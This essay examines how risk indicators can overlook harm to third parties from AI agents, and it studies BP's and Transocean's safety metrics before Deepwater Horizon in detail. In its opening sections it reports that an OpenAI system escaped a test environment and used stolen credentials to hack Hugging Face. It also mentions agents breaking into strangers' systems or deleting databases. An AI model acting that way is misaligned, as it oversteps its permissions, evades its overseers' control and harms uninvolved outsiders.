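# How organisational risk metrics can hide catastrophic harm to third parties from AI deployment

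## What does a risk measure count, and whom does it leave out?

Organisations that run dangerous operations track the danger with numbers. A refinery counts injuries, an airline counts engine failures, and managers follow each number over time as a sign of how well they are controlling a risk. Safety specialists call such a number an indicator. Indicators influence which problems reach the board, where repair money goes and sometimes who gets a bonus.

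A risk indicator can improve while the danger grows. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, companies took low injury rates as proof of safety. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now track their own risk indicators, but much of the harm AI could cause would fall on people who neither build nor use it. Whether the indicators would show a growing danger to those people is an open question, and answering it requires some terms from safety engineering and risk management.

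### Developer, deployer, user, third party

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools and little human supervision. A freight company might connect a model to its booking software so that an agent can arrange deliveries. The laboratory that trained the model, such as OpenAI, is the developer, the freight company is the deployer, and the dispatcher who tells the agent what to deliver and where is the user. The agent might then send so many requests for a delivery slot to a small warehouse's server that the server crashes and the warehouse loses its order records. The warehouse is a third party, or outsider, because it does not run the agent, does not work for the company that runs it and never chose to use it.

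These roles depend more on the event than on the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google and Microsoft both build models and sell services on top of them. An AI company can also be the outsider, as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was when an OpenAI system hacked it. According to Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the system had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details in the hack.

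The people who bear a risk are often not the people who could reduce it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but put most of the responsibility on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Four questions about any measure

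Behind every measure of risk lie answers to four questions: whose harm it counts, what kind of event, over how much exposure, and whether the counting happens before or after something fails. The recordable injury rate, a common measure of workplace safety in the United States, makes a convenient specimen. It is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year:

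rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A plant where 1,000 people work 2,000 hours each, and eight of them suffer such an injury, has a rate of 0.8.

The subject of harm is the person, group or organisation whose loss a measure counts. For the injury rate, this is the workforce. If gas drifts from the plant and puts forty townspeople in hospital, the plant's rate stays at 0.8 because none of them was at work there.

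A worse event can count for less than a milder one. A broken wrist and a severe burn each add one to the count, while a gas leak that happens to injure nobody adds nothing. A death also adds nothing to the US rate, which excludes fatalities, as *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) mentions in a footnote.

Exposure is the amount of activity over which events are counted. The injury rate measures it in hours worked, and aircraft failure rates usually measure it in flight-hours. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation industry's limit on failures that would prevent a safe landing, which is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure a century. For AI agents, a natural unit might be tasks run. The choice of unit matters to outsiders because the rate per task can fall while the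 total number of harmful events rises. If a developer halves the share of tasks in which its agents damage a stranger's property, but the number of tasks grows tenfold, strangers suffer five times as many damaging events as before.

Too little exposure causes a different problem. A single industrial site can go many years without a death, so its managers learn almost nothing from an annual death rate. Hopkins argues that a regulator can still use the rate for the whole industry.

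Risk measures also differ in timing. A plant can count injuries, which come after a failure, but it can also count things that come before one, such as the share of its alarms that technicians test on schedule. Specialists call measures of preventive work leading indicators and measures of failures or harm lagging indicators, though they disagree about where to draw the line between them.

### Two meanings of risk

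Before anyone designs a risk measure, the definition of risk has often already determined whose harm to count. Two definitions from the same standards body lead toward different answers.

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's guideline ISO 31000, is meant for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation applying the guideline, whose stated scope is risk "faced by organizations". Effects can be good or bad, so the possibility that a product sells unexpectedly well is also a risk. The guideline defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. On a literal reading, an event that affects none of the organisation's objectives has no consequence, even if it seriously harms other people.

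ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the other definition for people who draft product safety standards. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition applies regardless of who owns the property. The probability takes into account exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. This last factor raises the risk for outsiders, who often do not know the system exists and cannot avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines risk as the probability and severity of a harm.

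In the warehouse example, suppose the lost records cost the warehouse $400,000 and two weeks of business, while the freight company spends $5,000 of staff time on the matter and hears no more about it. The freight company could accurately rate the crash as about as serious as a van breaking down, because its objectives are to deliver on time and make a profit. An equally accurate measure of harm would count the warehouse's losses.

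A lawsuit would bring a company's own loss closer to the harm suffered by outsiders, but an outsider might not sue. After the OpenAI break-in, Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, called for a way to hold companies accountable but said that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). A claim might also fail. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne doubts that negligence law is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to third parties. A company that had taken such care would not be negligent, and the third party could be left to bear the loss. Publicity can also have consequences for a company. Tucker describes congressional inquiries and calls for regulation after several developers disclosed break-ins,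 so the event was significant for OpenAI, though a similar break-in that nobody disclosed might not have been.

ISO 31000 can count harm to outsiders, but only if one of the organisation's objectives covers them. Its definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision affects, and an organisation can adopt the objective of not harming outsiders, which makes harm to them a consequence like any other. Guide 51 has no such condition. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring Guide 51's content for the most capable AI systems, namely that it is aimed at settings where protecting human life and physical integrity comes first.

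The two definitions also lead to different limits on risk and different remedies. One established technique, risk-bearing capacity, sets the limit at what an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that standard, a rich company may run larger risks than a poor one, even if the same people would be harmed. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. Limits in the UK nuclear industry are also based on harm. In the figures Ziosi and colleagues quote, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, whatever the owner's finances. The same paper does not count risk transfer, such as insurance, as mitigation, because transfer does not itself reduce harm. Insurance would protect the freight company's budget and might compensate the warehouse, but it would not make the server crash less often.

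Guide 51 also covers outsiders imperfectly. Its procedure starts by identifying users and "others affected by the product", but a later step evaluates the risk to the "affected user group". Its list of harms does not include loss of privacy or discrimination.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), criticised existing international AI standards for tending to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, whereas the EU's AI law is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. CEN's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, starts from the hazards of AI systems instead. Its drafters finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of public enquiry, according to a trade-union publication, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Under some voluntary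 guidance, such as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), developers should already identify foreseeable impacts on individuals, groups and society. But a company can do that in a single assessment and still have no indicator of harm to any of them.

Even writers who consider third parties classify cases differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks whose consequences stay mostly with those involved in an activity from risks that spill over onto third parties. Economists call such spillover costs externalities. Chin places AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks among the risks that stay with those involved, although most victims would have had nothing to do with the model and would count as third parties under the definition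 used for the warehouse.

### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers at hazardous industrial plants distinguish personal safety from process safety. Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, stresses that the distinction is between types of hazard. Personal safety, also called occupational safety, concerns falls, crushings, electrocutions, vehicle accidents and other hazards that harm individual workers and may have little to do with what the plant makes. Process safety concerns hazards from the processing itself, such as releases of toxic or flammable substances and the fires and explosions that can follow. These can wreck the plant and kill many people at once.

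Most injuries and deaths at work come from personal hazards, such as falls and vehicle accidents, so an organisation's injury statistics mainly reflect how well it manages those. A plant can have an excellent injury record while its pressure vessels corrode. Hopkins cites the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an impeccable rate of injuries causing lost work time before it exploded, but was managing its major hazards quite poorly.

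He observes that nobody in the airline industry would judge how well an airline manages air safety by its rate of staff injuries. Those injuries might come from baggage handlers straining their backs or cabin crew scalding their hands. Crashes have other causes, so an airline that wants to know about them has to measure something to do with flying. This seems obvious for aircraft, perhaps because everyone can picture both kinds of accident. It was less obvious in refineries, where the word "safety" covered both.

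Hopkins argues that the fault in BP's injury measure was that it measured personal safety. He was replying to an independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries after Texas City and criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the number of audits of ladder use, would have been no better a guide to explosions.

### The wrong hazard and the wrong subject of harm

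The airline comparison is about what kind of event a measure counts. It doesn't address whose harm the measure counts, and a company can get one of these right and the other wrong. The examples in the table are invented, except for AI agents breaking into strangers' systems, which has happened.

| Subject of harm | Measure of minor, frequent harm | Measure of a hazard that could cause disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
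| The operator and its staff | Plant: workers' sprains and cuts. AI: staff hours lost to a chatbot's mistakes | Plant: equipment lost in explosions. AI: company databases that its own agents delete |
| Outsiders | Plant: neighbours' complaints about smells. AI: complaints from people about whom a chatbot gave false information | Plant: injuries in the town from toxic releases. AI: break-ins by agents into strangers' systems |

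A chemical plant that counts its neighbours' complaints about smells is measuring harm to the right people but from the wrong hazard. The complaints may have no connection with the valve that could release a lethal cloud. A plant that records every explosion by the cost of its own lost equipment is tracking a deadly hazard but counting only harm to itself. It would record almost no loss from a toxic release that poisoned the town and left the machinery intact.

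The lessons an industrial disaster offers for AI depend on whether the company measured the wrong hazard or measured harm to the wrong people. The people who died at Texas City were working on the site, so their deaths are strong evidence about the first error but do not by themselves show what happens when a company makes the second.

A measure can also protect outsiders without mentioning them. Process engineers count losses of containment, which are unplanned escapes of hazardous material from the equipment that should hold it, and a leak counts regardless of who is downwind. The nearest AI equivalent would be a count of the times an agent gets outside the systems it has permission to use, whether it reaches the company's own databases or the warehouse's server.

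Harm to an operator's own staff is a poorer proxy for the risk to outsiders in AI than in a refinery. Refinery workers are closer to the explosive material than the town is, so a plant that protects them from explosions will usually protect the town to some extent. The freight company's AI booking agent poses no danger to the company's staff, who may be on a different continent from the warehouse.

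## Why did safety measures fail before the Deepwater Horizon blowout?

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and ignited. The explosion and fire killed 11 workers and injured 17, and the well discharged into the sea for 87 days. As the operator, BP had designed the well, and regulators treated it as the company mainly responsible for safety. Transocean, a drilling contractor, supplied the rig and most of the people on it.

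After the Texas City explosion, two teams of investigators told BP to manage process safety separately from personal safety. In response, BP drew up a new management system and began sending its directors a quarterly set of safety indicators. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told shareholders that the company's "intense focus on process safety" was continuing.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, gives the most detailed account of why this was not enough in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016). One reason was that BP's drilling department in the Gulf had barely begun to introduce the new system, although BP reported that by 2009 it had introduced 80% of it across the company. "We were just getting started", a senior manager told investigators, according to the Board's *Offshore Safety Performance Indicators* (2012).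 Delay doesn't fully explain the failure, because BP's Gulf managers already had a scorecard that included process safety figures.

### BP's scorecard for 2009

People at BP called the scorecard the Maroon Book. The table gives its 2009 figures, which the Chemical Safety Board reprinted. Where there are two numbers, the first is for BP and the second for its contractors. "Leading" is BP's own label.

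| Line in the scorecard | Reported for 2009 |
| --- | --- |
| Major incidents | 0 |
| High-potential incidents | 11, of which 1 concerned process safety |
| Reports on lessons from such incidents (leading) | 9 |
| Workforce deaths | 0 |
| Rate of injuries causing days away from work | 0 / 0.1 |
| Recordable injury rate | 0.9 / 0.54 |
| Recordable illness rate | 0.09 / 0 |
| Process safety incident index | 21 / not reported |
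| Fires and explosions | a dash |
| Losses of containment | 26 / 2 |
| Flammable gas releases | 11 / 0 |
| Oil spills | 8 / 1 |
| Volume of oil spills | all under 100 barrels |
| Overdue plant inspections and tests (leading) | no number |
| Major-accident risk assessments completed (leading) | no number |
| Actions closed from those assessments (leading) | no number |
| Overdue actions from safety audits | 0 |
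| Approved changes to audit actions | 0 |
| Actions closed after incident investigations | 100% |

A manager reading from the top would have seen a good year, with no deaths and no major incidents. But both injury rates were above the 0.34 that BP reported for its whole workforce that year.

The middle of the table shows that BP tracked process safety as well as injuries. It counted 26 losses of containment and 11 releases of flammable gas in its own operations, and it combined the severity of leaks, fires, injuries and environmental damage into an index. But all of these measures record incidents that have already happened, and the index had no figure for contractors, who did most of the drilling.

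BP labelled four safety measures as leading indicators but left three of them blank. The fourth counted reports on lessons from incidents, which staff can write only after something has gone wrong. If the other three had been filled in, managers could have seen whether anyone was inspecting equipment on time and assessing the risk of a major accident.

The reassuring lines at the bottom depend on what people enter into the system. If nobody investigates an incident, it produces no actions that could become overdue.

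BP's quarterly report for directors and senior executives, the Orange Book, covered the company's oil and gas production worldwide. It contained no safety targets for judging the results and no information on the state of critical safeguards. The vice president for drilling in the Gulf at the time of the blowout had a performance contract with several goals for containing costs and none for process safety. In the week before the blowout, the drilling department's leaders reviewed safety trends and, according to the Chemical Safety Board's 2012 presentation, concentrated on injuries and deaths.

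### Kicks and the blowout preventer

Drillers keep a well filled with heavy fluid, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the pressure in the rock is greater than they allowed for, oil or gas flows into the well, which drillers call a kick. The crew has to notice the kick and close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting rams on the seabed. If they are slow, gas can enter the pipe that leads up to the rig, and a blowout can follow.

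The number of kicks therefore measures how often the first safeguard fails, and the crew's response time measures how well the next one works. The Maroon Book included neither measure, although rigs working for BP had experienced several kicks. Transocean did count kicks. Its review of 2009 listed 121 well-control events on wells it drilled for 32 operators, and classed 71 of them as kicks. Transocean was most worried about releases of fluid onto the rig from the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig.

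On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond to a kick at Macondo. BP's rules required a report in its incident system and an investigation into the underlying causes, but BP issued no investigation report. One of its supervisors on the rig later said that recording these events was not normal practice in the deepwater Gulf. BP did study the geology of the kick, but the Chemical Safety Board found that it did so to reduce lost drilling time.

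A crew on another Transocean rig, the Sedco 711, had also responded late to a kick in the North Sea in December 2009. Mud and hydrocarbons reached the rig floor but did not ignite, and the blowout preventer sealed the well. Transocean wrote an advisory on the lessons but did not communicate them effectively beyond the North Sea, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012).

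The scorecard also omitted the condition of the blowout preventer. Every week, BP and Transocean tested the parts they used in daily drilling, but those tests could not reveal hidden faults in the emergency systems. The Chemical Safety Board found a miswired valve and defective wiring in the preventer's two control units. It also found that, for a long period, the ram meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well could not have done so reliably in an emergency.

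Transocean's own paperwork contained warnings about the blowout preventer. The company recorded ten changes to the device between 2003 and 2009, but marked it as safety-critical in only four of them. In 2006, 2008 and 2009, staff disabled an automatic closing function because it leaked. The approved forms listed a risk assessment as necessary, but omitted how long the rig would operate without the function and the conditions in the well. In 2004, Transocean had turned one of the preventer's rams around at BP's request to save time and money during pressure tests, which left one fewer ram to control the well.

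The Board admits that it chose these possible indicators in hindsight. Transocean's review is also evidence that counting kicks does not prevent a blowout, since the company had the figures and its crew still responded late. But BP's Gulf managers did not receive the kick figures, and Transocean did not use them to set its executives' bonuses.

### Nine small spills

The people who died on the Deepwater Horizon worked there, just as the victims at Texas City had worked at the refinery. Unlike the Texas City accident, the blowout also did very large-scale harm to people who had no part in drilling the well, including those who lived or fished along the Gulf coast.

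BP's scorecard did include a measure relevant to third parties: a count of oil spills, which covers harm to the sea and shore even if no worker is hurt. For 2009, the scorecard listed nine spills, all under 100 barrels, so their combined volume was less than 900 barrels.

The Macondo well released about 3.19 million barrels (134 million gallons) of oil, according to *Plan for Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Natural Resource Injury Restoration* (2016), an overview from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. *Incident Overview*, a chapter of the official damage assessment, takes this figure from the court case between the government and BP. The nine spills of 2009 could have totalled at most 900 barrels, and the Macondo release was more than 3,500 times that. At its average rate over the 87 days, the well released 900 barrels about every 35 minutes.

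The spill count tracked harm to the right parties, but in a year without a blowout, such a count measures only how well a company controls leaks of a few barrels. It indicates the danger of a blowout only if small leaks and blowouts have common causes, and a low count does not show that they do.

Counting spills is also misleading because a small spill counts as much as a large one. In its annual reports, BP counted 340 spills of one barrel or more across the whole company in 2007, 335 in 2008 and 234 in 2009. If the Macondo spill had happened in 2009, it would have raised that year's count to 235.

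Officials who assessed the damage had to consider much more than the number of barrels spilled. The Department of the Interior's *Historic NRDAR Settlement Reached for Deepwater Horizon Spill* describes studies of coastal wildlife refuges and national parks, migratory birds, endangered species and the public's lost recreation, while NOAA studied marine mammals and the deep sea. The Maroon Book had no entry for any of these, and a fishing crew kept in port by the oil would not have changed its figures.

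When BP listed the risks for the Macondo well, it estimated that an uncontrolled well-control event would cost $1 million to $3 million. Its rules required further reduction of risks that size only "where cost beneficial", and the team proposed none. BP later agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government, which a judge approved in April 2016. The settlement shows how far BP had underestimated its own exposure, though it doesn't measure what each fisher or coastal business lost.

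The team based that estimate on the wrong event, a well that BP would have to abandon because of a problem underground, rather than a blowout. The method also directed attention to the wrong losses, since even a perfect estimate of BP's repair bill would have left out damage to the coast. It defined risks as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives", much as ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives. The form had categories for safety and the environment alongside cost and schedule, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the Macondo list lacked health, safety and environmental impacts.

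### The operator and the contractor

After Texas City, BP had developed a better procedure for assessing the risk of rare, severe accidents, because it had concluded that ordinary risk assessment handled them badly. The procedure required staff to estimate the likelihood and consequences of events such as blowouts, examine the safeguards and show that the risk was steadily falling. It rated severity by harm to health, safety and the environment. The top of the scale covered accidents that could kill a hundred people or more.

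In January 2010 BP named blowouts as one of its two greatest major-accident risks in Gulf drilling and placed the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But it carried out its full procedure for these risks only on rigs it owned. It owned one drilling rig in the Gulf, Thunder Horse, and hired the rest. Most of its blowout risk was therefore on rigs it had left out, even though its policy called for studying contractors' work with their cooperation.

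BP and Transocean had agreed that Transocean's safety system would govern work on the rig. A five-page joint document was supposed to fill any gaps between that system and BP's. Its central table covered six subjects: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. Only incident reporting could have had much to do with a blowout. When the companies amended their contract in September 2009, they included some requirements on major hazards, but these would not apply until September 2010.

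At a meeting in May 2008, BP's Gulf drilling leaders saw a proposal to settle with contractors which company would look after each safeguard. According to the presentation, the "BP Wells Team" was ultimately responsible for managing the risk. The Chemical Safety Board found little evidence that BP pursued the plan with its contractors.

Transocean mostly measured the behaviour of individual workers. Everyone on its rigs had to hand in a card each day describing a safe or unsafe act they had seen. This made it easy to spot missing safety glasses, but not a miswired valve on the seabed. Crew members said safety meetings dealt with the number of cards rather than their contents, and some feared a card would get a colleague sacked. In a survey shortly before the blowout, only 46.3% of participants felt able to report a risky mistake of their own without fear of reprisal. Donald Holmstrom, a former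 Chemical Safety Board official, gave that figure at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018).

A formal risk assessment of the rig did not help either. In 2004 Transocean judged the consequences of a blowout extremely severe but its likelihood low, because none had happened on the Deepwater Horizon. Its scale allowed a medium likelihood only after a blowout on that rig. The assessment made 27 recommendations, 23 of them about matters such as warning signs, protective equipment and storage lockers. According to the Chemical Safety Board, none addressed major accidents.

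Transocean's president, Steven Newman, saw part of the problem in September 2009, when he told senior managers that the company's so-called leading indicators were just different counts of incidents, and that "they have nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". By October the company had missed all five of its safety targets for the year, including a target of no deaths (it had four). In its letter to shareholders, the company expressed regret for the deaths and reported its best-ever injury rate, 0.77, in the same sentence.

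### The celebration and the bonuses

On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that had cost a worker time off. The executives had drilling expertise but focused on personal safety during the visit, including the lessons of an injury on another rig.

That same day the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They had no written procedure for the test and no written criteria for passing it. They ran it several times in different ways and wrongly concluded that the well had passed. Seven years without a lost-time injury did not show whether the cement was sound.

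The regulator was also rewarding good injury records. BP was a finalist for a federal offshore safety award at the time, and the two companies had already won 15 such awards between them. The Chemical Safety Board found that the awards' criteria focused on personal safety.

Transocean left its bonus formula almost unchanged after the disaster. In the 2009 version, 70% of a bonus depended on financial results, 20% on safety and 10% on new rigs. The safety part combined the recordable injury rate, a score for how badly each incident could have hurt someone, and the number of heavy objects dropped from dangerous heights. In the drilling industry's formula for the injury rate, a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

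For 2010, when 11 people died on its rig, Transocean calculated an injury rate of 0.74, lower than the year before. Together, the injury rate and the severity score gave a payout of 115% on the safety part of the bonus. A committee of directors then set the injury component to zero because of the deaths, but the payout was still 67.4%. The company told shareholders that, by these standards, 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After a public outcry, Transocean apologised, and the executives' safety bonuses went to the families of the dead.

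This episode is unusually good evidence about the measure itself. The disaster had already happened and everyone knew about it, yet the formula still produced an above-target result until people overruled it. In other cases, one can argue that managers misread a sound statistic, or that a hidden danger had not yet affected it.

### Good injury records at other sites

In July 2010 Hayward wrote to BP's staff that injury rates and deaths had been falling before the blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend". But injury rates measure a different kind of accident, and the Chemical Safety Board lists several other sites that had good injury records despite serious process hazards.

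The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, had low recordable injury rates before an accident in 2008 killed two workers and injured eight. Staff had skipped a safety review before starting up new equipment and were not adequately trained to use it. At the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a heat exchanger nearly 40 years old burst on 2 April 2010, killing seven workers a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award. Hazardous leaks had become routine there, and Tesoro was not monitoring the actual operating conditions of the equipment that failed.

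CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, won the same award in 2010 for its low injury rate in 2009, a year in which it had a major fire and a release of hydrofluoric acid, a dangerous chemical. The injury rate failed to reflect a serious accident in the very year it covered. The Esso gas plant at Longford was more like Bayer and Tesoro, because its impeccable lost-time injury rate failed to predict a later accident.

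These cases show that a low injury rate does not prove control over major hazards. They cannot be used to estimate how often a site with a good record goes on to have a disaster, because investigators look for such records after an explosion, so refineries with equally good records and no explosion are left out.

Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 refineries, 80 have low injury rates and 20 have high ones. Over ten years, four of the 80 and three of the 20 have a fatal explosion. Most of the explosions, four out of seven, happen at refineries with good records, yet those refineries have a 5% chance of an explosion, compared with 15% for the others. If only one of the 20 had exploded, the chance would have been 5% in both groups, and the injury rate would have carried no information about explosions. An investigator could make the same alarming list of four disasters after good records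 in both cases, so the list alone can't show whether injury rates help predict explosions.

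## Does a low rate of minor harm mean a low risk of disaster?

The belief that a good injury record lowers the odds of disaster goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published *Industrial Accident Prevention*. According to *Examining the foundation*, an article in Safety+Health magazine, Heinrich wrote that out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety specialists usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Dunlop notes in *Beyond the safety triangle* that nobody can check the ratio now because the insurance data Heinrich used are no longer available.

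EU accident statistics do form a rough triangle, with many minor accidents for each fatal or disabling one, as *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) points out. The disputed inference is that a company with fewer minor accidents will have proportionally fewer major ones. Manuele calls this a myth in an article for safety professionals.

Hale (2002), in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, objects that the belief depends on minor and major accidents having the same causes. Sometimes they do. Hale gives the example, repeated by Dunlop, of an object that falls from a crane and may kill someone, graze them or miss. The cause is the same each time, so a building site can learn about the risk of a death by counting the misses. But most minor injuries at a chemical plant come from activities like walking around the site, and Hale remarks that getting people to hold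 the handrail won't do much to prevent a chemical disaster. An earlier version of the paper calls the belief in common causes "only partly true". Hale advises working out how each kind of major accident could develop, then looking for the small events along that path.

Suppose a chemical plant has 100 injuries in a year, 96 from slips, falls and vehicles and four from leaks of hot or toxic material. The plant fits handrails and enforces speed limits, and five years later the 96 everyday injuries have fallen to 48. Meanwhile its pipes have aged, and leaks now injure eight people a year. Total injuries have dropped from 100 to 56, although the hazard that could destroy the plant now injures twice as many people.

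### How much of an injury rate is luck

Even as a measure of everyday accidents, an injury rate is less exact than it looks. A company whose staff work 2 million hours in a year and suffer 10 recordable injuries has a rate of 1.0. But the number of injuries depends partly on how safe the company is and partly on luck, such as whether a dropped wrench lands on a foot or beside it. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events happen in a given period. If a company has x injuries, the long-run averages that fit its record at 95% confidence are roughly

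x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

For 10 injuries, this range is 5.4 to 18.4, so the company's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. If the underlying rate is exactly 1.0 and nothing about the company changes, the company will still have seven injuries or fewer in more than one year out of five, and its managers can then announce an improvement of at least 30%.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of calculation in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (TRIR, or total recordable incident rate, is another name for the recordable injury rate). They found that a company needs about 300 million hours of work to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place, and about 30 billion hours to justify two, which is how Transocean reported its rates. Thirty billion hours is a year's work for 15 million people.

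The same researchers tested the rate on 15 years of monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked at ten construction organisations. They describe the rate as 96–98% random, because their best model predicted it correctly in only 2–4% of trials. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, and most companies change their management and safety programmes substantially in that time. The researchers also found no association between injury rates and deaths.

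The paper's figure of 3.26 trillion hours for the size of its dataset looks wrong, because it would mean that ten organisations had more than 100 million full-time workers between them. If the real total was 3.26 billion, the data may have included only about 16 deaths, based on Construction Industry Institute figures of five deaths in 1.02 billion hours of work. That is probably too few to rule out a moderate link between deaths and injury rates. Also, even if a company's figure for next month is "random" in the sense that nobody can predict it, a dangerous company can still have a higher average than a careful one.

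Larger counts are easier to interpret. At Texas City, the annual number of losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 in the run-up to the explosion. If the refinery's true average had stayed at about 503, the counts for two years would typically differ by about 32 by chance (the square root of their sum). The actual difference was 208, and the probability of one that large would be below one in a billion. Leaks may come in clusters, which would increase the chance variation, but even if it doubled, the rise would be well outside the normal range. More thorough reporting could still explain some of the rise, since the test can't distinguish more leaks from more reports of leaks.

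### Twenty years without a disaster

Most sites have never had a disaster, so their count is zero. To see how much a zero is worth, suppose that a plant averages r disasters a year. Its probability of going n years without one is e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n quiet years, the highest rate that still fits the record at 95% confidence is therefore

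r = 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication in a given procedure. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without one could still have a true complication rate of 3%.

For a plant that has run for 20 years without a disaster, the limit is 0.15 disasters a year, or about one every seven years. A plant that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years, but in an industry with hundreds of such plants, some would. A plant would need 30,000 years without a disaster to show from its own record that it has less than one in 10,000 years. Pooling the records of many plants helps, as *Thinking about process safety indicators* points out, but a good industry average doesn't show that every plant is safe.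 Hazardous industries therefore also study smaller failures that could have led to disaster.

The rule gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. After a single day without a disaster, the limit is three disasters a day, which is not a believable rate for any plant. People already know something about the risk from the plant's design and the history of similar plants. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including that knowledge in the calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper limits can also mislead, because the pessimism compounds. If ten plants each go 20 years without a disaster, their limits add up to 1.5 disasters a year for the group. But the group has also gone 20 years without a disaster, so its limit is 0.15 a year.

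### Comparing injury records with accidents

Testing whether injury rates predict disasters requires studying many sites, including those where nothing went wrong. In *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) matched the 1996–2000 injury records of 1,086 US plants that stored dangerous chemicals with the chemical accidents each plant had reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. At 53 plants, an accident had caused a death, an evacuation, an order to shelter indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage. Because these outcomes include harm to neighbours, the study is more relevant to third parties than most research on workplace safety.

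Those 53 plants had injury rates 24% lower than the others. Plants with high injury rates tended to hold smaller amounts of dangerous chemicals, which could explain why they were less likely to have a serious chemical accident. Poultry processors, for example, injure many workers but have much less on site that could explode or poison a town than petrochemical plants do. Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each plant a hazard score, based on how much of each chemical it held compared with the amount at which the law required a risk management plan.

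Once they allowed for this score, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either the serious accidents or a separate group of chemical accidents that had injured someone. Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 employees a year, about three times the average, seemed somewhat more likely to have an accident that injured people, but this could have been chance (p = 0.14). They conclude that their data don't support treating a low injury rate as a sign of low accident risk, and give only limited support to treating a high one as a warning. With only 53 plants in the serious group, they could easily have missed a modest link.

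Better evidence for Heinrich's idea comes from mining. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
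| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of incident predicted deaths when considered alone. But large mines have more incidents of every type and more deaths, and most of the effect disappeared when Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other types of incident. The two kinds of ordinary injury, which made up about 99% of non-fatal injuries, then added almost nothing to the prediction.

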